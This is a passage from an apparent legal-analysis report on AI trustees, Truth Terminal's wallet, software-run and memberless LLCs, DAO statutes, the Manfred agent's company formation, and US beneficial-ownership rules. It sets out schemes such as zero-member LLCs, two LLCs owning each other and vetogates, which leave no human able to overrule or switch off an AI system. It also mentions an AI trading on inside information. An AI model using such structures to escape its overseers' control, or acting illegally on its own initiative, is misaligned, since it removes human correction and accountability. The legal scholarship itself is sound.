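Solum's main question was whether software could itself be the trustee. He imagined it taking over in three stages. At first, a program invests the money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee reviews its work and makes the final investment decisions. Later, the program invests better than people do, and the creators of trusts start to require trustees to follow it. One human can then administer thousands or tens of thousands of trusts, signing what the program prepares and making decisions only in cases such as a lawsuit by a beneficiary. In the third stage, someone setting up a trust leaves out the human trustee, perhaps to save the fee, or because human trustees sometimes steal, or lose money by overruling the program.

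The first objection Solum considers is that a trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, and a program has no money. He answers that the program could carry insurance, which might cost less than a human trustee's. But an insurance policy is a contract, and under current law a program cannot be a party to one, so a legislature that wanted AI trustees would also have to let programs make contracts.

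Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. Solum replies that if punishment is meant to deter, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring. He concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent system might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information gathered from other AI systems. That concession matters more for today's AI agents, which choose how to carry out their tasks, than for the rule-bound program he had in mind. He doubts that punishing a program makes sense if the point is to give wrongdoers what they deserve or to teach the public a lesson. The law punishes corporations despite similar doubts, though their owners feel the punishment.

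The other objection is that a trustee needs judgment. Solum imagines a program buying Russian bonds at bargain prices after the revolution. A trustee might also have to choose fairly between a beneficiary who needs income now and another who will inherit what is left, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Some of these problems can be avoided by choosing simple trusts with a single beneficiary, or by ending the trust or bringing in a human when difficulties arise. Solum also notes that human trustees often make bad decisions in litigation. In 1992 he thought the ability to cope with complex novelty was "not on the immediate horizon". A current language model could easily recognize why the bonds were worthless, so this objection has weakened much more than the one about responsibility.

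Solum argues that a human who stands ready to take the hard decisions for an AI system is not the real trustee. The system might run thousands of trusts and call on its human reserve in a few cases or none, and it would be odd to credit all that work to someone who had never seen the files. He compares this to a friend who agrees to act as trustee on the understanding that a lawyer will step in if there is a lawsuit. If no lawsuit comes, nobody would say that the lawyer had been the trustee all along.

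He found no legal category of limited-purpose trustee, so anyone who may serve as trustee of a simple trust may also serve as trustee of a complicated one. He therefore concluded that an AI system could serve only if it was good enough for general work, which includes handling novel situations, judging fairly and making the decisions a client makes in litigation. He saw advantages in a new, limited category for simple trusts, with lower costs and less risk of theft, but would not allow it if an unexpected lawsuit would leave a trust with nobody to handle the case. As trustee of the invoice company's shares, an AI system could vote the director out in its own name.

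### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a language model that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand developer, set up as an art project to post on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to the account in *Truth Terminal*. Three months later it began endorsing GOAT, a crypto token whose total market value later passed $1 billion. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* values the model's own token allocation at over a million dollars, and admirers called the model the first AI millionaire.

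In a post reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey wrote that he managed the model's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, "trust or similar", designed to meet the model's needs. He said he would leave the wallet's holdings alone until transparent governance was in place. He also held 1.25 million GOAT of his own.

In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation for Truth Terminal. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that a review had found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the model's management, and that he was moving these responsibilities to the foundation, which could hire staff and buy computer chips. CoinGape adds that he had assembled a council of people as the model's agents and advocates. Ayrey called the structure a short-term solution on the way to an autonomous entity,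 according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*.

By then the holdings were worth $43 million on paper, spread over more than 500 joke tokens. CryptoRank warned that selling them quickly would nearly destroy the projects behind them, so the usable wealth was probably far smaller.

A crypto wallet can make it unclear who owns the tokens in it, because whoever has its secret key can move them, and a program can use a key. But having the key does not make the program an owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an AI agent transact without human approval but does not free it from human control, since its operator can still shut it down.

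Truth Terminal has never owned the tokens. Before the foundation existed, the most likely legal owner was Ayrey, who had the wallet and, according to the review, was responsible for it. A donor might have argued that he held the gifts on trust, but a trust for the model would have failed because it had no legal beneficiary. The foundation owns whatever he has since transferred to it. Pandey does not name the country whose law governs the foundation, so it is hard to say who, if anyone, could sue if the people running the foundation spent the treasury on something else.

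## LLCs whose agreement hands decisions to software

A nominee director or a trustee can always stop following an AI system, because the office or the property is legally theirs. Since 2014, Shawn Bayern has developed a proposal under which software could "inhabit" an LLC, leaving no owner or manager to overrule its decisions.

The argument rests on LLC statutes leaving most of a company's structure to its operating agreement. Delaware's LLC act declares a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Bayern, in *Business Law Beyond Business*, concludes that a contract can now in effect own property and enter into other contracts. He writes that even a dog could control a company if the operating agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger.

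### From one owner to none

Suppose the operator of the invoice business wants to move it into an American LLC and leave the AI system that already runs it in control. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps. The operator forms an LLC with himself as its only member. He has it adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the system determines, within any limits he sets in the agreement. He transfers the business's assets to the LLC, along with any hardware the system runs on. Then he withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

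One person can form an LLC, and an LLC can own property. An agreement that hands decisions to software is more unusual, but companies already pay their owners according to formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues generalise from this to an "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", by which a company's constitution can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the company's own acts. Under this principle, the program is a term of the agreement and not a manager, so Delaware's requirement that a manager be a "person" doesn't apply to it. Solum suggested that a program directing a trustee would likewise be a term of the trust.

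Bayern requires the system's output to be verifiable, so that a court could establish what the system had decided. This is easy with a pricing formula, but a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The agreement would therefore have to identify the model, treat a particular log as the record of its decisions, and say what happens when the supplier retires the model. Another legal scholar, Lauren Scholz, has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a drafter can make the LLC's agreement as definite as necessary.

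Once set up, the company could hire people for whatever the software couldn't do, such as opening a bank account or appearing in court. If it ignored a lawsuit, it would lose by default. In 2014 Bayern thought AI was probably not yet good enough to work out how to respond to a lawsuit. A current model would work out that the company needed a lawyer. Bayern later suggested keeping a lawyer on retainer with power only to respond to lawsuits, which would work with much simpler software.

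### Ninety days without a member

The operator's withdrawal is the step most open to challenge. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute on which more than twenty states have based their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Florida Statutes' *Events causing dissolution* (2023) and Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2024) both contain this rule. If it applied to the invoice LLC, the company would dissolve 90 days after the operator withdrew unless it gained a new member.

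Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, replies that the operator can draft the agreement to override the 90-day rule. The uniform act's list of provisions that an agreement may not change includes court-ordered dissolution for fraud or oppression but not the 90-day rule. He acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight. The best evidence for his reading is the drafters' comment on the 2013 version, which he cites in his 2019 essay. It describes the act's dissolution rules as defaults, except those on dissolution by a court or the state, which makes an oversight less likely. But states do alter uniform acts when they adopt them, so the answer for any company depends on its own state's list.

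The Florida and Utah statutes also contain an exception that could bring a human back. The company survives if a new member joins with the consent of "transferees" who hold the right to most of its payouts. Transferees are entitled to an LLC's payouts without being members, and under the uniform act a member who leaves ordinarily becomes one. So the operator could withdraw from the invoice LLC and have himself readmitted a month later. His heirs might also gain admission after his death. Anyone who wanted the separation to last would have to give up the payouts as well as the membership, or write the agreement to avoid this rule too.

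Delaware's rule is less favourable to Bayern. Under the Delaware Code's *Dissolution* (2023), an LLC exists perpetually unless its agreement sets an end date, but it dissolves if it has no members, subject to exceptions. One exception applies if the agreement specifically provides for admitting a member after the last one has gone, and a member is admitted within 90 days "or such other period" as the agreement allows. A drafter could perhaps set that period at a century, but the exception still requires a new member to join eventually, so it is a poor fit for a company designed never to have one.

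New York lets an LLC go without members for 180 days or "such other period" as its agreement provides. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern treats this as explicit permission for memberless LLCs. The permission seems narrower than he suggests if the period is meant for finding a new member, as it is in Delaware.

After dissolution, the invoice LLC would continue to exist while it wound up, collecting what it is owed, paying its creditors and distributing the rest. Winding up can take years, people who are not members can carry it out, and Bayern sees no reason why an algorithm couldn't control the company meanwhile. But a company that is winding up is supposed to finish its existing business, not sign up new subscribers. Burri, who wrote with Bayern on the subject, grants in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* that most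 of their techniques rely on rules designed only for transitional phases. He asks whether an entrepreneur should be allowed to prolong a winding up merely to keep an AI system in its company.

### Two LLCs that own each other

Bayern describes a way to avoid a memberless company. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an agreement that defers to the software. He makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member that is a legal person, so the 90-day period never starts and Delaware's rule on companies with no members doesn't apply.

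Critics of the memberless LLC find this version more plausible. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) calls Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform acts "questionable" where a company has no members. But he thinks a pair of LLCs, which he calls a "dyad", is probably possible in all or nearly all US states, because their statutes let one LLC be a member of another. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, also seems to concede that an LLC's owners could in practice let software run it. Bayern quotes him as seeing no provisions that "would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

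Delaware corporation law guards against a similar manoeuvre by barring a corporation from voting shares it owns in another corporation that controls it. Otherwise, the controlling corporation's directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes generally have no such rule. Bayern adds that neither LLC would need to vote, because the agreements already settle who decides.

As the only member of A, B keeps the power, by default, to amend A's agreement or vote to dissolve A. Because B does what the software determines, the software could rewrite its own instructions. If the operator of the invoice business had forbidden the company to borrow money, that limit would last only as long as the agreements made it hard to amend. The arrangement also depends on both companies surviving. If the state dissolved A over an unpaid fee and A ceased to exist, B would lose its only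 member.

LoPucki extends the idea to corporations, which Bayern had thought unsuitable because they need human directors. Relying on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate of incorporation abolished the board and named an LLC as manager, and the state issued the charter. He then proposes a parent and a subsidiary that manage each other. The parent would hold all the subsidiary's shares and issue none of its own.

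LoPucki sees a weakness in the shareless parent, because a few courts have treated the people behind a corporation as its owners even though it never issued stock. His remedy is to make the founder a company too, which then renounces its rights and dissolves. BA 230 Corporation is some evidence that Delaware's filing office will accept such a certificate, but no court has had to decide whether the arrangement is valid. LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime and wants governments to prevent such companies.

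### Reading the LLC acts as a whole

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that the case for the memberless LLC relies on one clause of a statute read in isolation from the rest. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. The acts assign management to members or managers, and New York's refers to a manager as "him or her", which he treats as a sign that the legislature expected humans to have ultimate control. He thinks courts would reject a reading that produced a result so far from what the legislature intended.

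Bayern's 2019 essay is mostly a reply to Scherer. Bayern argues that a definition cannot override the operative rules, and that New York's definition does not apply where "the context otherwise requires". The same statute provides for periods when an LLC has no members, so having none cannot by itself end the company. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so the fact that every LLC falls into one category or the other does not show that anyone is managing it. The statute's pronouns do not limit management to humans, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

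He also points out that legislatures have already accepted LLCs without members. Virginia lets an LLC form without members and sets no default deadline for finding any. The uniform act is designed to allow "shelf" LLCs, which a law firm might form in advance and keep until a client needs one.

Bayern's arguments about definitions and pronouns are stronger than Scherer's. The shelf LLC helps Bayern less, as he partly admits, because it is waiting for its first member, as a family company might wait for an heir. These examples show that an LLC can exist without members for a time, but Scherer can still argue that the acts, taken together, treat this as a gap that somebody will fill. The uniform act's list of provisions that an agreement cannot change is a good answer to Scherer in states that copied it, but not in Delaware, where the statute describes how the gap has to be filled.

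Bayern's other reply is that the question would reach a court late and in an awkward form. He imagines a robot-run LLC buying a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the LLC. He asks what wrong they have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money. A court might well see no reason to undo the sale.

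But neighbours are unlikely plaintiffs. The founder's heirs would have a better reason to sue, since they could claim that the invoice LLC dissolved 90 days after he left and that they are entitled to what remains after its creditors are paid. A customer with an unpaid judgment might argue that the founder never really gave up the company. Both claims would be about money rather than the software's role, but a court would have to decide whether the LLC still existed to resolve them.

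No court seems to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by an AI system. Bayern cited no such decision in 2019 and treated a lawsuit over one as hypothetical, and any later ruling has not become well known. Until a court rules, a bank or supplier that deals with such a company is relying on Bayern's interpretation of the statute.

### Members who could change the agreement

A cautious founder might avoid the dispute by remaining the LLC's only member and promising not to interfere. Bayern considers this fragile. By default a sole member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time, so the operator could hand the invoice business to the AI system and take its profits days later. He would be in much the same position as the shareholder of the English company, who can replace the director.

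Bayern's solution is to keep the members but make it nearly impossible for them to act. He uses the term "vetogates", which in political science means the points at which opponents can block a bill. In his extreme example, an LLC pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, and its agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision or amendment. Twenty have already accepted a further payment to vote no, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour. In a more realistic version, four supporters of the project can overrule the software only if they all agree, and they contract with one another not to try.

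Even an LLC with a single member can make its agreement hard to change. Under the uniform act, the agreement can allow amendments only if an outsider approves or some condition is met. A willing company could hold this veto, but the software could not.

Under the uniform act, a member can ask a judge to dissolve an LLC if it is not reasonably practicable to carry on its activities in line with its agreement. Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* also lets a member petition if those in control are acting illegally, fraudulently or oppressively. Judges rarely dissolve a working company. A Delaware court said it grants the remedy "sparingly", and Bayern thinks that a judge would measure the company against the agreement's own purposes. If that purpose is to let software run an invoice business, and the software is running it, the deadlock among the members is part of the agreed design.

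However, each extra member is another person who could petition a court, so a founder who recruits 1,000 strangers gives all of them that option. Bayern suggests contracts to discourage them from using it. A memberless LLC has nobody inside it who could petition. The pair of LLCs has only A and B, which could sue only if the software decided to. Oversight of those companies would fall to outsiders, such as creditors suing over debts or a state that can dissolve a company administratively.

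### Why one permissive state might be enough

Bayern's argument needs to succeed in only one state, because under the internal affairs doctrine the law of the state where a company was formed governs how it is run, wherever it does business. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the doctrine to corporations in *VantagePoint v Examen* (2005), and the uniform act has a similar rule for LLCs. If one state's courts accepted a memberless LLC, the invoice business could register there and sell to customers in the other 49. LoPucki finds the same doctrine alarming because a company could avoid a new restriction on AI control by moving its registration elsewhere and leaving its operations where they were.

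The doctrine settles who may vote, who may manage and usually whether the company still exists. It doesn't exempt the company from other states' rules on taxes, consumer protection or licences, and a customer in Ohio can still sue it. Bayern insists that an LLC run by software remains subject to regulation like any other LLC.

It is uncertain how other countries would treat these LLCs. Burri thinks that countries recognise one another's companies partly because they are familiar with the forms and their uses, and that it is unclear how far they would tolerate a novel one. German lawyers have debated companies with no members since Max Hachenburg wrote about them in 1915. Most now accept that a German limited company can continue after losing its last member, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

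One German argument against permanently allowing such a company is that it has no body capable of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues think this argument is much weaker when software can make the decisions. Germany requires human managing directors, so a person would still have to sign.

### Statutes for organisations run by code

Several states have passed statutes for companies that run partly on blockchains, which are ledgers kept jointly by many computers. These companies are often called decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Their rules are written into smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically when set conditions are met. Members usually vote with digital tokens. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) describes the statutes as accommodating businesses that operate entirely through computer code.

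Vermont lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology", and Bayern cites this as a sign that legislatures welcome companies whose human managers have less discretion. Wyoming lets a DAO register as a kind of LLC. As first passed in 2021, its statute let a DAO choose management by its members or by a smart contract, but allowed smart-contract management only if the contract could be updated. The statute also dissolved any DAO that went a year without approving a proposal or taking any action.

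Tennessee allows an LLC to organise as a "decentralized organization" and be managed through smart contracts. At least one member must sign the founding document. The state's definition of a person includes companies, so one such organisation could apparently form another without a new human founder, although somebody would still have to deliver the papers. Utah went further and created a type of legal entity for DAOs that is separate from the LLC.

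These statutes let code count votes, move money and carry out decisions without anyone's approval, but none of them makes the code a member. An AI system that held enough tokens in its own wallet could swing a vote in practice, but the tokens would legally belong to whoever was responsible for the wallet, as with Truth Terminal's wallet. The statutes were also written for a different purpose, to let a large group of token holders own property together without each being liable for the group's debts.

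Bayern has questioned whether the new forms are necessary. *Shawn Bayern CV* (2026) lists a forthcoming chapter titled "Are Bespoke DAO Forms Needed in Organizational Law?", and on his reading of the ordinary LLC acts, the new forms add little. A founder might still prefer Wyoming's statute to his four steps, because Wyoming's legislature has approved of management by code. Delaware's 2026 draft bill would close both of Bayern's routes and offer a supervised form of AI management instead.

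### Gervais and Nay in *Science*

In 2023 Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, an AI researcher, introduced scientific readers to the zero-member LLC in a *Science* essay on "interspecific" law, meaning law that covers more than one kind of intelligent being. Lifeboat Foundation's *New analysis in Science explores artificial intelligence and interspecific law* states as fact that the legal framework for such companies already exists. An article on Technical.ly makes the same case to general readers, noting that several states do not require humans to oversee an LLC and that in some an LLC can be left with no human owner, for example when all the partners have died.

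Legislatures wrote the 90-day rule for LLCs whose partners have all died, so the example proves that a company can briefly have no owner, which Scherer does not deny. The article's conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed point, though, because teaching AI systems to obey the law, as it proposes developers do, would be just as useful in a company with a compliant human owner. But the proposal relies on whoever chooses the system. The operator of the invoice business writes the operating agreement before he leaves, and the LLC acts don't require him to pick software trained to follow the law.

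## Registered agents and what is checked when a company is formed

Anyone forming one of Bayern's software-run LLCs must, as with any other LLC, file a document with a state and name a registered agent in it. The agent only passes on lawsuits and official mail to the company. It has no say over the company's money, contracts or votes, so an AI system would not gain control of the company by serving as its registered agent.

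### What happens when a lawsuit arrives

An AI system could not itself be the registered agent of an Ohio LLC. *Section 1706.09 Legal agents of limited liability companies* of the Ohio Revised Code requires the agent to be a natural person who lives in the state, or a corporation, partnership, LLC or similar organisation with a business address there. A firm run by software could qualify. But the Ohio Revised Code (2025), in its rules on agents for out-of-state corporations, describes a firm's usual place of business as one where an individual with authority to accept lawsuits is generally present. Delaware has a similar rule, so a registered-agent firm run by AI would still need a person at its office to accept lawsuits.

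A registered agent's duties are light. Ohio law requires the agent to forward lawsuits and official mail to the company's last known address, according to *Ohio Registered Agents*, a page by Registered Agents Inc., which sells the service. The agent does not have to answer a lawsuit.

Suppose the invoice business is now an LLC, and a customer sues it for $30,000 because it lost her records. She has the papers delivered to the registered agent, and the time to respond, usually a few weeks, generally runs from that delivery. The agent emails a scan to the address on file, which may be an inbox that only the AI system reads. If the system treats the email as junk, or understands it but has no lawyer to send it to, the customer can ask for a default judgment. The court decides for her because nobody has disputed the claim, and she can collect from the $70,000 in the bank. Bayern's idea of keeping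 a lawyer on retainer only helps if the lawyer learns of the lawsuit, so a founder might appoint the lawyer's firm as registered agent.

A company that stops paying its agent or misses its state filings can also lose its "good standing", the state's confirmation that its registration is in order. Banks and buyers often ask for proof of good standing. The state can eventually end the company's registration. For corporations, the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1701.07 Statutory agent* (2025) covers both the agent and the cancellation and reinstatement of a company's articles.

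### Forming an LLC in the United States

The operator first files with the state. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to sign a document that gives the company's name, the agent's name and street address, and the agent's signed acceptance. Some LLCs must add a further statement. The law does not require the names of the members, the manager or anyone who controls the company, and an employee of a formation service can sign. If one does and the agent is a firm, the articles need not identify any human connected with the business.

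State offices mostly check that a filing is complete and the name is free, and they take the contents on trust. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme that exploited this. The ring altered or invented business registry records, then opened accounts as the payee at about 30 financial institutions. The banks relied on registry records whose contents came from whoever filed them. The Ohio Secretary of State's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the US Justice Department's fraud division lists identity theft and business impersonation among the harms the two want to reduce.

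The second step, appointing the registered agent, happens as part of the first. The agent has to consent in writing, but the Ohio filing does not show whether the agent knows who its customer is.

The company then needs an employer identification number (EIN) from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. This third step does require a human being. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant except a government body to name a "responsible party", who "must be an individual (that is, a natural person), not an entity". The applicant gives that person's social security number or individual taxpayer number, or writes "foreign" if the person cannot get either. Companies could name another company until 13 May 2019, when the IRS ended the practice as a security measure, according to the law firm Foster Garvey (2019).

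The responsible party is whoever ultimately owns or controls the company, or has enough power over its money to direct the company "as a practical matter". The AI system that runs the invoice business nearly fits that description, and only the requirement that the responsible party be a natural person plainly excludes it. The operator qualifies for as long as he can take the money or switch the system off. State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* explains that a nominee, who acts in name only, can never be the responsible party or sign the application, which rules out a nominee paid $400 a month to sign.

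This rule is hard to apply to a memberless LLC. Its founder can truthfully name himself when he applies, because he is still its member. Once he withdraws, the company has 60 days to report its new responsible party, and there may be no one who fits the definition. The IRS makes an exception for government bodies but not for companies that no human controls.

The IRS does little to check whom an applicant names as the responsible party. Online applicants receive an employer identification number immediately, which leaves time to match a name with a social security number but not to investigate who controls the company. Staff check mailed and faxed applications more closely. IRS guidance tells them that these applications cannot list an entity as the responsible party. If an LLC with the same name in the same state already has a number, but with a different address or responsible party, staff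 ask for a dated certificate from the state. Applicants who give false information can face penalties. The IRS also issues only one number per responsible party per day, so an operator who wanted 200 AI-directed companies under his own name would need 200 days.

Opening a bank account is the last and most demanding of the four steps, and usually the only one at which anyone compares a name with an identity document. Chase's *Get ready to open your business checking account* lists an EIN or other tax number and official documents that establish who owns the business. Someone acting under a power of attorney needs the original document and two forms of identification, so software cannot fill that role. Chase also asks for the name, home address and date of birth of each owner with 10% or more. Banks must by law identify the people behind a company, with limits that the next section covers.

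### Manfred

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company for itself. Justice Conder, ClawBank's developer, told CoinDesk that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first time an AI agent had "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation" (Griffin, 2026). *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* also includes a video interview in which Conder said that Manfred was built to trade crypto and might start by the end of the month.

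According to *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, Manfred completed the IRS form online and received an EIN within seconds. It then opened a federally insured bank account in the company's name and set up a crypto wallet.

That sequence starts at the third step. An EIN is a tax number, and only the state filing creates a company. Griffin and BlockEden.xyz do not say which state Manfred's company was registered in, who signed its articles or who its registered agent is. Conder called it a corporation, while BlockEden.xyz and Claw Times (2026) call it an LLC.

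The accounts also conflict over the human role. BlockEden.xyz writes that no human signed the founding documents, but argues that the IRS form must have named Conder or somebody else as the responsible party, or else contained a statement that the IRS would regard as inaccurate. Likewise, the bank must have accepted some human's identity documents or made an unexplained exception. Claw Times adds that a human has to co-sign the initial filing. Rentier Digital (2026), a commentator's blog, says that Conder filled in a form, but also describes the agent sending the requests that produced the number and the account.

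Most likely, software filled in the forms using a human's name and tax number. Conder is the obvious candidate, but none of these accounts reproduces a document that names him. The tax form could settle the question, but the IRS treats it as confidential. The state filing is public, but in a state with rules like Ohio's it doesn't have to name an owner.

Claw Times says the company "belongs to the agent itself", but this is legally impossible because software cannot own shares and the Ohio Revised Code, like other states' laws, requires an LLC's member to be a "person". The owner is presumably Conder, his firm Fraction Software in Kent, Ohio, or some other person, who can withdraw the money or delete the agent. A company with no owner would raise the disputed questions about memberless LLCs, but ClawBank has not claimed that the company has none. BlockEden.xyz quotes ClawBank as saying that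 "ownership and tax rules" still apply "where required".

BlockEden.xyz also asked whom the company would name in a federal ownership report. It need not name anyone, because a rule in force from 14 August permanently exempts US companies (PwC, *Treasury stablecoin proposal and FinCEN beneficial ownership rule*, 2026).

Manfred seems to have done the clerical work of a paralegal or formation service from start to finish, with little or no help. That is an advance in what software can do, and it makes companies cheaper to create. But it gave Manfred no more legal standing than a paralegal gets from filling in a client's forms, and a paralegal, unlike Manfred, could have formed a company of her own.

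### Services that sell formation through AI agents

Several firms now sell this clerical work. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) announced on 28 May that an agent could form a legal entity and open its bank account in a single conversation through Meow, a financial services company, and that "each agent can run its own LLC". However, Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* asks for a passport or driver's licence for each authorised signer, and for the details of anyone who owns or controls 25% or more of the company. For a solo LLC, that is "you and only you". The agent may control the email address on the account.

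Bank of Bots, another US company, says it issued the first loan to an AI agent. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* reports that the agent applied, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money in a crypto wallet. According to the article, however, its human operator had passed the identity check. Since a program's signature legally counts as the act of whoever uses the program, a court would probably treat the operator, or a company the operator was acting for, as the borrower.

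These descriptions come from the vendors, who have good reason to emphasize the agent's independence. Even so, both the Meow and Bank of Bots arrangements require a human to show identification.

### Making registered agents check ownership

States ask for little when a company is formed, but they could require registered agents to collect more. *Transparency, Privacy, and Personal Security in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), a proposal that a registered-agent firm put to US secretaries of state in January, suggests that agents keep each company's contact details, shareholder information, bylaws and LLC operating agreement, check that these records are good, and produce them immediately when a government agency asks.

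The firm argues mainly that its proposal would protect privacy. Many people who run a business from home have to put their home address on public filings, where data brokers collect it. The proposal cites the 2025 shootings of two Minnesota lawmakers and their spouses by a man who had found their addresses online. Under the proposal, companies would instead list the agent's office as their point of contact, and the agent would hold the private details.

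For an AI-directed LLC, the useful record would be the operating agreement, because it shows that the company has agreed to do whatever a program determines, and the state filing does not. An investigator could read the agreement on the day she asked for it. She would learn much less about a company like the English invoice business, where a director obeys the software out of habit and no company document has to mention it. In either case, an agent who only stored the papers would not know who configured the system.

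The proposal does not estimate its costs. It is presented as needing no additional regulation, but it also calls for states to require better checks from agents, which is regulation. Agents would pass the expense on to their customers, most of whom are ordinary small businesses. The firm making the proposal sells the service that would become more valuable, and each agent would be checking a customer who pays its fee and could move to a competitor that checks less.

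Unpaid agents pose another problem. Ohio lets any resident serve, and Delaware lets an LLC be its own registered agent. A founder who is his own agent would be vouching for himself. States would have to either ban this, which would force every small company to hire a firm, or leave a gap that dishonest founders would be the first to use.

New Zealand's experience with nominee directors suggests that firms with something to lose become more careful. They might also refuse any company that looks unusual, including an honest one run by software. Delaware's 2026 draft is narrower and would place stricter duties on the registered agents of companies managed by AI.

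## Finding the human behind a company

Tax offices, banks and police forces ask for a company's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, but seldom ask how the company makes its decisions. Most countries take their definition of beneficial owner from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and covers companies in its Recommendation 24. Because the definition requires a natural person, the search for a beneficial owner cannot end at another company or an AI system.

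### The test and its last resort

Under FATF's test, the searcher first looks for any human who holds a controlling ownership interest, directly or through other companies. Countries usually set a threshold for this, which should be no higher than 25%. If nobody reaches it, or if the person who does may not really be in charge, the searcher looks for control by other means, such as a contract, a family tie or a right to appoint the directors. If that also turns up nobody, the searcher records the senior managing official. This last step produces a name whenever the company has a human manager, but it doesn't establish that the manager controls the company.

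The result for the invoice business depends on how the operator has arranged things. The table covers the case where the AI system makes all the everyday decisions and everyone tells the truth.

| Arrangement | Step that finds someone | Name on the record |
|---|---|---|
| The operator owns the shares | Ownership | The operator |
| A nominee shareholder holds them for him | Ownership, looking through the nominee | The operator |
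| He has left a memberless LLC but can still rewrite the system's instructions | Control by other means | The operator |
| Two LLCs own each other, he has no power left, and a nominee manager signs | Senior managing official | The nominee |
| The same two LLCs with no human manager | None | Nobody |

The first three results are useful. An official who finds the operator has found someone who can change the system or switch it off, even if the operator has never heard of the $18,000 hosting contract.

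The ownership step fails for the two LLCs because the chain runs from A to B and back to A without reaching a human. The search then falls back on the nominee manager, so it can end with a nominee even though FATF's own glossary states that a nominee director is never the beneficial owner.

FATF tightened the standard in 2022. Information about owners must now be adequate, accurate and up to date, and accuracy has to rest on verification (FATF 2022). *Verification of Beneficial Ownership Information* (2024), from the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), a regional body, says that adequate information must identify both the humans and the "means and mechanisms" through which they exercise control. The operator's standing instruction to sign whatever the system sends is such a mechanism. A registry that applied this definition would record the instruction, and the AI system would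 then appear on the file as the way the operator exercises control.

### The United States

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a national list of beneficial owners. The Act required most small companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In March 2025, an interim FinCEN rule exempted all companies formed in the United States, and the final rule of August 2026 made the exemption permanent. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, but only their foreign owners. FinCEN will also delete what US persons have already filed, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

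The Act is still law. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 5 October 2026, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). Three weeks later, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the final rule. They argue that it exempts more than 99.9% of the companies the Act covers, which Congress never authorized FinCEN to do. They also want to stop the deletion FinCEN plans to carry out by February 2027, as National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) reports. The Treasury defends the rule as relief for millions of law-abiding small businesses.

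The government has conceded in court that a future administration could withdraw the exemptions, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026). That would restore the duty to report but not the deleted records, which the administration would have to collect again.

New York has its own ownership-reporting law for LLCs, in force since 1 January 2026. Its drafters borrowed the federal definitions, so the federal exemption narrowed the state law too. The legislature voted to separate the state definitions from the federal ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the change on 19 December 2025 because she did not want New York businesses to face heavier burdens than federal law imposes (Holland & Knight, *New York LLC Transparency Act*, 2026). Only LLCs formed outside the United States and authorised to do business in New York now have to file. If the invoice business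 were a New York LLC, it would not have to report its owners to the state or federal government.

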